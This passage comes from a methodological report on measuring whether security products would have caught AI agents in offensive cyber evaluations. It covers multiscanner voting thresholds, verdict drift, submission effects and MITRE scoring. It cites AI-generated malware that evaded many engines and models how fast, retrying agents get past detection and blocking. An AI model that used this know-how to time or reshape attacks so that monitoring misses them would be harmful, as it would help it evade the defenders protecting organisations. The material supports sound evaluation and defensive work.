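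The same problem could affect programs written by AI. *MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) used small open-weight language models to write malicious Python code, packaged the code into 977 standalone programs and submitted them to VirusTotal. The engines detected nothing in 45.71% of the programs. The paper presents this as a gap in existing defences, but a VirusTotal scan doesn't show what installed products would have done when the programs ran. The detections in the other 54% are also hard to interpret, because some engines may have reacted to the packaging and not to the malicious code.

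Evaluators can check for this with matched harmless files. No published AI evaluation appears to have done so, but the method follows from the one Zhu and colleagues used:

1. For each type of artifact, write or choose harmless programs of similar size in the same language. For an agent's Python program, these might sort a list or report free disk space.
2. Build them with the same compiler, packaging tool and settings as the agent used. If the agent's program had no digital signature, leave the harmless ones unsigned too.
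3. Check that the service has no earlier record of the new files.
4. Submit them to the same service on the same day as the agent's files.
5. Compare the two groups separately for each engine.

Suppose an engine flags 12 of the agent's 20 programs and 8 of 20 matched harmless ones. The packaging alone seems to trigger a flag 40% of the time. If that rate also applies to the agent's programs, the engine would have flagged about 8 of them whatever they did. It would then have detected something more specific in 4 of the remaining 12 programs, or a third. With only 20 files in each group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so evaluators need many more files or should pool several runs.

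A flag caused by packaging has some value, because an installed product with the same rule would flag the agent's program too. But it would also flag the company's own software when developers package it the same way, and the company might respond by adding exceptions. The flag gives little reason to expect the product to detect the same attack in a plain script.

False alarms also vary between installed products. In the September 2025 test by AV-Comparatives, McAfee detected 99.3% of the malware in online scans and Kaspersky 98.1%, but McAfee raised 46 false alarms and Kaspersky 3. Panda raised 85. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms, since flagging files freely can make a high detection rate easier to reach.

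Sometimes it isn't clear whether a flag is a false alarm. Abrams describes a program that showed a message and played an embarrassing sound through the computer's speakers. Of 36 engines, 16 flagged it, some labelling it a joke and others giving it names associated with password stealers. Abrams considers both flagging and ignoring it reasonable. The same ambiguity arises when an agent uses a legitimate administration tool, which an engine may label "riskware" or "potentially unwanted". Evaluators should save the label with the verdict, because such a label doesn't mean the engine recognised an attack.

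### How many engines have to agree

VirusTotal doesn't combine its engines' results into a single verdict, so researchers usually set a voting threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file before they count it as malicious. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's results. Of these, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at one engine.

The rule "any one engine flags it" produces many false alarms because there are so many engines. Suppose that 70 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them flags a given harmless file is 0.99^70, or about 49%, so about 51% of harmless files would be flagged by at least one engine. If the rule required at least five engines to flag a file, the false alarm rate would fall below 0.1%.

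Data on harmless programs shows the same pattern, even though real engines don't make independent mistakes. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) scanned harmless programs in sets of 1,000, and only 11 programs were wrongly flagged by more than 5 of VirusTotal's 59 engines.

Under the rule, the most easily triggered scanner also largely determines the result. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) used three scanners to examine 67,453 skills, which are packages of instructions and files that add abilities to AI agents. Of these, 52.8% were flagged by at least one scanner. SkillSpector flagged 48.71%, while VirusTotal flagged only 7.75%. A report that gave only the combined figure would mostly reflect SkillSpector's warnings.

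According to *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, a flag from one or two engines may be a false alarm, and a file that eight or more engines flag is much more likely to be malicious. But requiring more engines to flag a file before treating it as malicious also misses considerably more malware. Even a single flag can be informative. Abrams describes a genuine component of a Chinese antivirus product that only one of 61 engines flagged. The file was harmless, but attackers often installed it together with malware, so finding it on a computer outside China was a useful warning.

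Several votes may also come from effectively the same engine. AV-Comparatives notes that G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine, and that AVG and Norton use Avast's. In a year of daily rescans, Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines whose verdicts were nearly identical on about 98% of files. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, vendors have long scanned suspicious files with one another's products, and some came to rely on this for their own detections, which can spread one vendor's mistake to others. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset for testing malware classifiers, allows for this by labelling a file malicious only if at least five products with no known relationship flag it.

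No single threshold suits every set of files. When Zhu and colleagues tested the ransomware against ordinary harmless programs, thresholds from 2 to 15 engines worked well. With the scrambled harmless programs, keeping precision above 95% required a threshold of about 45 to 55, which detected only about half of the ransomware. Evaluators can scan their own matched harmless files to see how many false alarms each threshold produces.

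These thresholds were designed to decide whether an unknown file is malicious. An evaluator usually knows from the transcript what the agent's program did, and wants to know whether a company's defences would have caught it. If 3 of 70 antivirus engines flag a program, the any-one rule counts it as detected, even though 67 engines missed it and most companies don't run all 70. Even a large majority of engines may not include the ones companies use. Abrams points out that detection by five products with most of the market can protect more people than detection by 30 little-used ones.

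Results are more informative when evaluators name each engine and report its result beside its results on the matched harmless files. For an overall figure, they can give the detection and false alarm rates at several thresholds, such as flags from one, five or ten unrelated engines. They should describe the result as detection by VirusTotal's engines, since even a flag from the right vendor doesn't show whether its installed product would have blocked the program or only raised an alert.

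## How verdicts change with time and with submission

An evaluator wants to know what a security service would have returned when the agent used a program, but a scan shows what the service returns days or months later. By then vendors have updated their engines, and they may have studied a copy of the file that the evaluator submitted earlier. A program that few engines would have flagged during the run can therefore look easy to detect a week later.

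### What can change between the run and the scan

A flip is a change in one engine's verdict on the same file between two scans. If a flip happens because somebody submitted the file or a similar one, it is a submission effect. The table lists the main causes of flips and how each distorts an estimate of detection on the day of the run.

| What changes | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Vendors update their engines after the run | Too high |
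| An engine's verdict flips at random | Either way for one engine; too high if a single flag from any engine counts |
| The file's reputation changes as it ages | Usually too high for malware, but sometimes too low |
| The evaluator has already submitted the same file | Too high |
| The evaluator has already submitted similar files from other runs | Too high, especially for later runs |
| The multiscanner adds or removes engines | Either way |

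Reputation can lower an estimate of how likely a live check was to detect a file. A program that an agent compiled inside the range has no history, and some products treat unknown files as suspicious. After the first scan, the vendor has a record of the file. If the vendor found nothing wrong with it, a later lookup may be less likely to flag the file than the live check would have been.

Uploading one AI model's files can skew a later comparison with another model. Suppose evaluators test one model in January and another in March on the same task, and the two models write similar programs. Engines may flag more of the March programs because vendors wrote new rules after studying the January uploads. The evaluators could then wrongly conclude that the second model writes programs that are easier to detect.

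Some early rises are genuine, because a connected product might have uploaded the file itself during the attack. If an agent used a program on one machine at 10:00 and on another at 14:00, a verdict that changed at noon could have protected the second machine, but a change three days after the run would have been too late for both.

### A year of daily rescans

The most detailed record of verdict changes is several years old. On 31 August 2018, Zhu and colleagues sampled 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal that day. About half were flagged by at least one engine, and the rest by none. The researchers then had VirusTotal rescan every program daily for 13 months and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines.

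The researchers counted 2,571,809 flips, or fewer than one for every hundred verdicts, so any one engine rarely changed its verdict on a given file from one day to the next. But with 65 engines, the average file had a flip about every two days. Nearly half of the files had fewer than ten flips in the whole period, and one engine, AegisLab, produced 14% of the total.

About 68% of the verdict flips were part of short glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back at the next scan. The first week had more flips than any other week, so an evaluator who waits a few days may be scanning when verdicts are least stable.

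Zhu and colleagues used each engine's version number and update date to look for causes:

- In 67% of flips, the vendor had updated the engine between the two scans. The researchers consider updates the main cause. However, VirusTotal's engines receive updates about daily, so many flips would coincide with an update whatever caused them.
- In 15%, the engine had the same version and update date in both scans but returned different verdicts. The researchers couldn't explain these flips.
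- In about 3%, VirusTotal seemed to be running older and newer copies of an engine on different servers. This probably explains why CrowdStrike's verdicts on 3,739 files briefly changed on a single day.
- In the other 15%, the version information was missing.

The effect of these flips depends on the voting threshold. With a threshold of one engine, 41.6% of the files changed overall label at some point in the study, compared with only 3.1% at a threshold of two. The share stayed below 10% for thresholds from two to 31 engines, then rose to 30% at a threshold of 40.

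A threshold of two worked well because most files in the sample had either almost no flags or a lot of them, so a few flips didn't change their labels. A new program written by an agent may get only a few flags, which would put it close to any low threshold. The 3.1% could therefore be too low an estimate of how often its label would change.

### How much detection rises

*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) was a far larger study, covering one year of the files VirusTotal received. IMDEA Software (2023), a research institute that ran the study with Norton Research Group, reports that 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the total, had no detections in their first scan but at least four in a later one. The researchers considered 41% to 47% of all the files malicious, so these 600,000 were about 0.7% of the malicious files. The true share is probably higher, because the study could not detect this change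 in files that nobody scanned again.

Malware that every engine misses at first therefore seems rare among the files people usually submit, but it may be much more common among programs that AI has just written. VirusTotal's engines detected nothing in almost half of the programs that Saha and Shukla generated, so the detection counts for such programs have more room to rise in later scans.

Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, followed 1,500 recent malware samples for 90 days. The average share of engines flagging a sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed nearly level. The samples came from MalwareBazaar, a public site where security researchers share malware, and were first measured 4 to 11 days after submission. Vendors had already had time to respond, so the study probably missed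 the earliest and steepest part of the rise. It also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of publication.

Older figures suggest a larger rise. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. In the paper's own VirusTotal data, 29.6% of rescanned files gained at least five detections, and only 0.25% lost at least five.

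Miller and colleagues also showed how later knowledge can distort a test. They trained a malware detector on 2.5 years of VirusTotal files, using only the labels available when each version was trained. It detected 72% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless files. When they trained it with labels collected months later, which no real detector could have used at the time, measured detection rose to 91% at the same false alarm rate. A late scan inflates an evaluator's estimate in a similar way, though not necessarily by the same amount.

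An engine can also stop detecting a file that it used to detect. For *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (2014), Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues submitted 2,185 malware files to VirusTotal repeatedly over 135 days. Trend Micro's HouseCall engine stopped detecting 537 of them at least once, although it missed very few files overall. AVG's and Comodo's engines never stopped detecting a file. Gashi and colleagues suggest that detections may be lost when a vendor removes a rule that causes false alarms, or replaces several specific rules with a more general one.

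Verdicts on Android apps also change in both directions. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset with updated scan records for more than a million apps, includes some that went from malicious to benign and others that went from benign to malicious. *LAMDA* recommends refreshing labels regularly, and *EMBER2024* collected its final labels at least 90 days after each file's first submission. Waiting makes sense for people who want to know whether a file is really malicious, but an evaluator needs the verdict from the day of the run, so the oldest scan is more useful than the newest.

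### Changes in the list of engines

VirusTotal's list of engines also changes. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) examined 25 million scan reports from 2006 to 2016. On average, about one engine joined or left each month. Fourteen disappeared between January and February 2009, and average agreement between pairs of engines rose from 58% to 68%. An evaluator who compared detection counts from those two months would have been comparing different groups of engines.

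Changing verdicts can have a large effect on results for a small set of files. In *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, Salem (2020) analysed 100 recent Android apps by hand and checked how well various voting rules matched the results. One rule called an app malicious if at least two of ten named engines flagged it. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, this rule scored just over 0.3 at the end of August 2019, almost 0 two weeks later, and about 0.45 after another two weeks. Salem attributes such swings largely to changes in VirusTotal's reports and to the few detections that new apps receive.

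To keep comparisons fair, evaluators can calculate detection rates only from engines that returned a result on every date. They should still report results from new engines separately, since a company might be using one of them.

### Why ten detections are not ten independent judgements

The six engines with nearly identical verdicts in the year of daily scans were Ad-Aware, BitDefender, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData and MicroWorld-eScan. Zhu and colleagues also found four smaller groups, and the five groups together contained 16 engines. One smaller group consisted of Cyren, Microsoft and two McAfee engines. If all ten engines in these two groups flag a program, their verdicts may provide little more information than two separate detections.

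Correlation between engines reduces the value of extra votes. By a standard formula, if *n* engines are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent engines. Ten engines are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent engines at a correlation of 0.5, and about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.1.

Correlation between products also makes changes over time look more significant. If Bitdefender adds a rule that matches an agent's program, several products that use its technology may begin flagging the program on the same day. A rise from 4 detections to 10 could then come from a single new rule at one vendor.

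Engines outside these groups can also influence one another. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often followed other engines. They may have been copying, but the researchers note that several vendors might also be reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

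Joyce and colleagues found that direct links between pairs of engines, such as copying and licensing, explained less of the correlation than earlier research had assumed. The relationships also changed considerably over the decade, so evaluators can't rely indefinitely on the groups from 2018 and 2019. They can look for current groups by checking which engines flag the same files in their own results, and count each group as one vote.

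### What submission does to later verdicts

Submission can change verdicts because VirusTotal passes files on to security vendors. *Nepenthes Honeypots based Botnet Detection* (2013) reports that, at the time, a vendor usually received a file if its own engine had missed it and at least one other engine had flagged it.

The closest thing to a direct experiment used harmless files. Around 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file, according to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with 20 clean files. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' engines detected the ten falsely flagged files.

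Kaspersky blamed cheap antivirus tests for rewarding such copying, but Securelist acknowledges that aggressive heuristics probably caused some of the flags. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by the rival vendor ESET, reports that several of the companies detected only one or two of the files. At least one company flagged every file, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that another antivirus company, Dr.Web, ran a similar experiment.

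The ten files without a false detection could have served as a control group. If other engines had flagged those files too, uploading alone would have explained part of the result. Securelist's account doesn't give the results for these files, so the experiment doesn't show what uploading does when no engine has flagged a file. It shows that one vendor's detection can spread after an upload, but not how often this happens. Vendors may also have changed their practices since 2010.

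Real malware from a run could have a stronger effect than these harmless files did, because a vendor that analyses it will find malicious behaviour. A rule based on that behaviour may then match programs from other runs, even if nobody has submitted them.

### Frozen products and the cloud

Antivirus testers once avoided the problem of later updates by keeping an old version of a product and testing it on newer malware. AV-Comparatives called this a retrospective test. A retrospective scan is nearly the reverse, because the evaluator submits old files to a newer service.

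WeLiveSecurity's *AV-Comparatives retrospective test and a word about false positives* (2008) describes one of these tests. The laboratory stopped updating 16 products after 4 August and tested them on malware it first received between 4 and 31 August. The products had no signatures made from the new samples, so any detections had to come from general rules and heuristics. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) describes a later round that tested 16 products on more than 23,000 samples gathered in a single week. Eight products earned the highest rating.

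Evaluators can do the same with the part of a product that runs locally. A product in an isolated range is already frozen at its last update. If evaluators save a copy of its virtual machine and keep the copy disconnected, they can scan the run's files months later with the rules the product had on the day of the run. They should also keep the copy's clock at the original date in case the product's behaviour depends on the date.

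The cloud part can't be frozen this way because it runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor changes its models and reputation data for all customers at once, and an evaluator has no copy of the earlier state. If the evaluator reconnects an old virtual machine, the old product queries the current cloud. Keeping the machine offline avoids this but removes cloud detection.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) measured general file detection and behavioural protection offline, and left features that depend on the cloud to the laboratory's other tests. The newest test listed on AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page is from 2015.

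Scan results can combine detection data from different dates when a product's local rules stop updating but its cloud lookups continue. For AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010), the laboratory last updated the products on 3 February and stopped adding malware on 10 February, but left the products connected to the internet during the test. Their local rules could therefore be a week or more older than the newest samples, while any cloud lookups used the vendor's current data.

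The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group of vendors and testers, adopted guidance on testing cloud products in 2009. Silicon UK's *Malware Testing Heads To The Cloud* reports that the six-page paper covered virtual machines, filtering the product's connections and the difficulty of repeating a test. AMTSO's *Documents* page now lists a later edition, *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016), in its archive.

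Nobody can rerun a query against the cloud service as it was last month, so the saved response to the first query is the only direct evidence of what the service returned then. Filtering the connection could let a product look up a file's hash without uploading the file, which would probably reduce the effect of submission on verdicts. But it would also disable the analysis that needs a copy of the file, so the result would describe the product with sample submission turned off.

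### Separating time from submission

Evaluators can measure the submission effect by holding back some of the files. The following numbers are invented.

An agent leaves 40 similar programs. The evaluator chooses 20 at random and scans them with one engine on the day of the run. A week later, the evaluator scans the same 20 again and the other 20 for the first time.

| Programs | Flagged on day 0 | Flagged on day 7 |
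|---|---|---|
| 20 submitted on day 0 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| 20 held back until day 7 | No scan | 9 (45%) |

Detection of the submitted programs rose by 40 percentage points. The held-back programs show how much of that rise would have happened anyway. Since the evaluator divided the programs at random, the engine would probably have flagged about 30% of the held-back ones on day 0 too. It flagged 45% of them on day 7, 15 points more. Nobody had submitted these programs before then, so the increase reflects vendor updates and other changes over time, plus any spread from the 20 similar programs the vendor already had.

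On day 7, the engine flagged 70% of the programs submitted earlier and 45% of those held back. Both groups went through the same engine on the same day, and the vendor had access to the same similar files. The groups differed only in whether the evaluator had already submitted them, so the other 25 points are the effect of a file's own earlier submission:

70 − 30 = (45 − 30) + (70 − 45) = 15 + 25

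An evaluator who used only the second scan of the submitted programs would report 70% detection, but the best estimate for the day of the run is 30%.

With 20 programs in each group, these estimates are very uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −15 to +45 points for the first effect and from −5 to +55 for the second, so chance alone could explain either one. About 180 independent programs in each group would shrink the margin to about 10 points either way. Evaluators would need even more if they used programs from the same run, which often share code and so aren't independent.

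To separate the effect of time from that of spread, the evaluator could also hold back every program from some randomly chosen runs. Suppose the engine flags 35% of these programs when it first scans them on day 7. If the vendor has received nothing similar from the evaluator, 5 of the 15 points are due to time and the other 10 to spread from similar files.

Separate runs may still produce nearly identical programs, particularly if the same model attempts the same task, so it is better to group programs by how much code they share and hold back whole groups. Even then, other people may have submitted similar programs written with the same model. The evaluator can't control this, and its effect will appear as part of the change over time.

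### A scanning schedule

The evaluator has to decide which files to hold back before submitting any of them, because a submission can't be undone. No published AI evaluation appears to use such a design. A practical schedule would be:

1. Remove exact duplicates and group the remaining files by similarity. Check whether the service already has a record of any file, using a hash lookup that doesn't upload it. Analyse known files separately, since other people's submissions have already affected their verdicts.
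2. Choose at random which files to scan immediately and which to hold back. Hold back some whole groups as well as some files within the other groups.
3. Scan the first set as soon as possible after the run, in random order. Use these first-scan verdicts for the main estimate. Even a few days' delay can matter, since verdicts in a commercial EDR product can drift within two days.
4. Scan a small random part of this set again on each of the next two days to measure short-lived flips.
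5. After a week, scan the held-back files before rescanning the first set, so that the new submissions of the first set can't affect them.

Submitting files in random order lets the evaluator check whether early submissions affect later verdicts within a single day. If the engine flags 20% of the first hundred files and 35% of the last hundred, the vendor may already be reacting to the early ones. If the evaluator had submitted simple scripts first and compiled programs last, the file type could have caused the same difference.

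When comparing models, evaluators should mix the files from all the models and submit them together. Vendors will then have had more time to update their engines since the earlier runs, but the engines will be the same for every model, and no model's files will arrive after vendors have studied another's. If the runs are months apart, evaluators could scan a random half of each model's files soon after its run and save the other half for a joint scan at the end.

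Zhu and colleagues recommend submitting a file on three consecutive days so that short glitches become visible. If an engine's results are "not flagged, flagged, not flagged", the flag is probably a glitch. However, repeat submissions give vendors more opportunities to study the file, and a flag that appears on the second day and remains on the third could be a result of the submissions themselves, so the schedule repeats scans for only a small part of the files. Evaluators can also learn how often verdicts flip by rescanning the matched harmless programs they use to measure false alarms, which gives vendors no additional malware to study.

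Evaluators should decide in advance how to combine results from repeated scans. If they count a program as detected whenever any scan flags it, extra scans can raise the detection rate but never lower it. The same is true of extra engines when one engine's flag is enough.

For every scan, evaluators should save the full report, the time of analysis, and each engine's version and last update. VirusTotal includes the version and update date with each engine's result, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* notes. If an engine's last update came before the run, its local rules can't reflect anything the vendor learned from the run's files, but its verdict may still have changed if the engine also uses the cloud.

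Looking up a hash on VirusTotal may return an old report because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, a simple query doesn't make the service scan the file again. An evaluator who wants a new verdict has to request a new analysis and check its date. Salem found that academic users couldn't retrieve earlier reports without an expensive commercial licence, so an evaluator who doesn't save the verdict from the first scan may have difficulty recovering it.

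## From a verdict to an action that would have been stopped

Suppose an engine flags one of the agent's programs on the day of the run. To conclude that a company would have stopped the attack, an evaluator has to accept five premises:

1. The service flags the saved artifact.
2. The product the company uses would also have flagged it when the agent used it.
3. The alert or block would have come in time.
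4. Somebody, or an automatic control, would have acted on it.
5. That response would have stopped the attack.

The evaluator observes only the first. If each of the other four has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of being true.

Vendors sometimes reason this way too. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, tests EDR products by re-enacting the methods of known attackers. After one of these tests, the vendor ESET argued that in real use its products would have blocked the ransomware samples at the first attempt. ESET credited the detection to a product other than the one MITRE was focusing on, so it at least had evidence from the attack itself, which a retrospective scan doesn't provide.

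### The verdict and the installed product

The best support for the first premise is a verdict from an engine that rarely flags matched harmless programs, taken from the first scan, before later updates can affect the result.

Even a sound verdict leaves out the agent's earlier actions, which an installed product could have considered too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, found signs that this matters. In its 2022 round, MITRE ran one chain of steps on a single machine to test detection, then split the same steps into four separate tests of blocking. In three of the four, only 55% to 73% of products blocked the attack, compared with 95% in two other tests. Shen and colleagues think the products had too few earlier steps to connect, but also note that these three tests used quieter methods.

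A file scan includes none of the context in which a program ran, so it can overstate or understate what would have been blocked. A program that no engine flags might still have triggered a block when it ran because of what the agent did just before.

To test whether an installed security product would have stopped an agent's program, evaluators can repeat the agent's earlier actions on a machine with that product and then run the program. Independent tests of whole attacks provide weaker evidence. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 business products reached the lab's 92% pass mark against 50 multi-stage attacks, some of which used tools built with AI assistance. This is an encouraging result for the products in general, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have recognised a particular agent's program.

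### How MITRE scores late detections

MITRE's detection tests grade how well a product detects each step of an attack. "None" means the product has no relevant data, and "Telemetry" means it recorded the event but did not flag it as malicious. Three higher grades mean it identified the event as malicious in increasing detail, up to the specific technique.

A late detection keeps its grade but gets the label "Delayed", according to the scoring rules that NSFOCUS, a Chinese security vendor, reproduces. The rules set no limit in minutes, and they exempt the short time that normal processing takes. In an example from the 2019 rules, a vendor's cloud models flag credential theft hours after it happened, and the product still gets the highest grade, with the "Delayed" label.

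Counting only the grades would therefore treat a prompt product and a very slow one as equals. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues calculate a separate quality score, the share of recorded steps with neither a "Delayed" nor a "Configuration Change" label. The second label applies when a detection appears only after the vendor changes the product's settings or rules during the test. It also applies when the vendor runs a new rule on old data, which is close to what happens when an engine is updated between a run and a scan.

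Under the 2019 rules, a product might collect a program or memory image that somebody had to analyse later to work out what the attacker might have done. MITRE classed this as a "residual artifact" and graded the step "None", reasoning that such a file is a by-product of the attack and reveals little about what happened. By that standard, a flag from a retrospective scan isn't a detection. MITRE dropped the category in the next round but kept the labels for delays and configuration changes.

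MITRE (2025) put more weight on blocking attackers in real time. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the blocking tests in that round also considered how far an attack had got, for instance whether the product stopped it before the attacker could steal credentials or secure lasting access. An evaluator of AI agents needs the same information, because whether a ten-minute delay matters may depend on when in the run it happens.

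MITRE's results are a limited guide to unfamiliar attacks. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out that MITRE names the attacker months ahead and that vendors configure their products for the scenario, whereas an agent gives no such notice. The product in question may also have no recent result, since only 11 vendors took part in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs.

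### Delay and the speed of an agent

Evaluators can convert a detection delay into the number of actions an agent completes before the detection arrives. In the experiments by Prinos and Brush, the automated attacker logged 2,388 events across 20 attacks, or about 119 per attack. An attack took one to two hours, so the attacker logged an event every 30 to 60 seconds on average. For two of Defender's blocking rules, the median delay between the attacker's action and the matching record was between 8 and 24 minutes, in which the attacker could have logged another 8 to 48 events. Some of this delay may be only in the reporting, because Defender combines repeated events from these rules into one record per process per hour.

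Security services staffed by people have similar delays. MITRE (2024) tested 11 managed security services, whose staff monitor customers' networks. CrowdStrike reports that it was the fastest, with an average of 4 minutes to detection, and Field Effect (2026) reports an average of 11 minutes for its own service in a 2024 MITRE test. Either would be quick against a person who needs an hour for each step, but an agent that acts every 30 seconds would complete 8 actions in 4 minutes and 22 in 11.

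Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a simple formula for this race. Suppose defenders discover an intruder at a constant rate λ, and the intruder needs time τ to get past each of *n* defences. The chance of getting past all of them before discovery is then

e^(−λτ*n*)

If defenders discover an intruder once an hour on average, and a human attacker needs 20 minutes for each of six defences, λτ*n* is 2 and the attacker succeeds about 14% of the time. An agent that needs only 2 minutes per defence succeeds about 82% of the time against the same defenders. If detection also became ten times faster, the agent's success rate would fall to about 14%.

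The constant rate is a simplification. A fast agent produces more events per minute, which may itself attract attention, and attackers often go slowly for that reason. Lohn also notes that AI may not speed up every part of an attack. For example, network scans are already automatic, and copying data out is limited by the speed of the connection.

To support the claim that a detection would have come in time, an evaluator needs the agent's timestamps and the product's usual delay for that type of detection, and a multiscanner report provides neither.

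### Alerts, blocks and the people who respond

A block takes effect on its own, but an alert changes nothing until a person or an automatic control responds. Whether the installed product would have blocked an action or only raised an alert depends partly on the company's settings. Prinos and Brush describe Microsoft's advice to start each Defender policy in audit mode, which only records matches, and to watch for false alarms for 30 days before switching it to block. The same product with the same rule could therefore block an action at one company and only record it at another.

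Even if an attack had raised an alert, staff might not have acted on it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two authorised test attacks by the US cybersecurity agency. The testers gained control of the whole Windows domain in both organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Many attacks never raise an alert. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) reports that organisations logged 58% of simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. Picus sells such simulations, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

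Analysts also have to pick the real attacks out of many alerts. Yang and colleagues, whom Prinos and Brush cite, found that security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

Automatic responses are more predictable, but products don't always block an attack as soon as they have the evidence. In one MITRE test that Shen and colleagues examined, a Word document downloaded a malicious program and ran it. By that point, 19 of 22 products had blocked the attack. The other three had also recorded the connected steps but blocked the attack later or not at all.

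Evaluators can make this premise more credible by stating which product a particular company uses, which detections it has set to block, and how long its staff took to respond in past exercises. They should also avoid counting ordinary failures as blocks. MITRE records a step as "Blocked" only if the product notifies the user that it blocked something.

### What an agent does after a block

The transcript of a run records what the agent did in a network where nothing intervened, and each command depends on the results of earlier ones. If a security product had deleted the agent's program at action 6, the agent would have received an error instead of the output it expected, and action 7 would probably have been different. The transcript from action 7 onwards would then not show what would have happened with the product running, and neither would the verdicts on any files the agent created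 later.

MITRE tests detection and blocking separately. In its detection tests, the attack continues to the end regardless of what the product detects. In its blocking tests, the product can stop the attack. A run in an isolated range without active defences resembles a detection test, and adding up the verdicts from later scans doesn't make it a blocking test.

In Prinos and Brush's early trials, Defender restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's attempts to steal credentials and move between machines. Several consecutive attacks left almost no results. Nobody could have predicted this by scanning the files from a single run, because it was partly caused by unresolved alerts from previous attacks, which had led Defender to rate the machines as high risk.

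A block doesn't have to end the attack, however. An agent that encounters one has several options:

- **Retry.** It can run the program again, or write a new version that does the same job.
- **Change course.** It can look for another route to the same goal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in which AISI had planted no attack path. Agents that can find their own way through a network may well be able to find a second way.
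- **Stop.** It may conclude that the task is impossible, or use up its token budget on failed attempts.

The method an agent tries next can greatly affect whether security products block it. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026), which presents the Picus data, reports that products blocked the same credential-theft tool 94% of the time when the attacker used it one way and 3% of the time when the attacker used it another way.

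On the other hand, each new attempt is another opportunity for detection, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out. They base the argument on Lohn's model of an attacker that learns. In this model, an attacker gets past a defence with probability *p* on each attempt, and a defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it. The attacker therefore needs (1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts per defence on average. If each attempt has a chance *u* of going unnoticed, the chance of beating all *n* defences without detection is roughly

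*u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

An attacker who must get past three defences, with a 25% chance of success on each attempt, fails nine times on average. If defenders notice 10% of failed attempts, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting through undetected (0.9^9). If they notice 20%, the chance falls to 13%. These figures are too low because they use the average number of failures, and some attackers succeed after fewer. Allowing for that variation raises them to 46% and 24%.

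Lohn assumes that once defenders detect an attacker, they remove it and repair the damage. If a product silently deletes one file and nobody investigates, the agent can keep trying, and the block only delays it.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The **share of actions flagged** is the number of flagged actions divided by all actions in the run. It depends heavily on what counts as an action. Shen and colleagues report that CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across the 20 steps of a MITRE test. Of the 174 smaller steps that made up those 20, CrowdStrike's product missed 22 and raised no alarm for 88 of the other 152, so it raised alarms for 64, or 37%. Evaluators should also count each action only once, however many engines or rules flag it. According to IT-Administrator, a single step in one MITRE round could produce several detections, which allowed rates above 100%.

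The **first flagged action** is the earliest point at which the defenders could have responded, so it can matter more than the share of actions flagged. If a product flags 10 of 20 actions, all after the agent has stolen the data, the detections may help investigators but can't prevent the theft. A single flag at action 2 might have let the defenders stop the attack before any data was stolen.

People usually want to know the **chance that the run would have failed**. That depends on the delay, the response and the agent's next move, so verdicts alone aren't enough to calculate it. A run can have a high share of flagged actions and a low chance of failure, or the reverse.

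### An invented run of 20 actions

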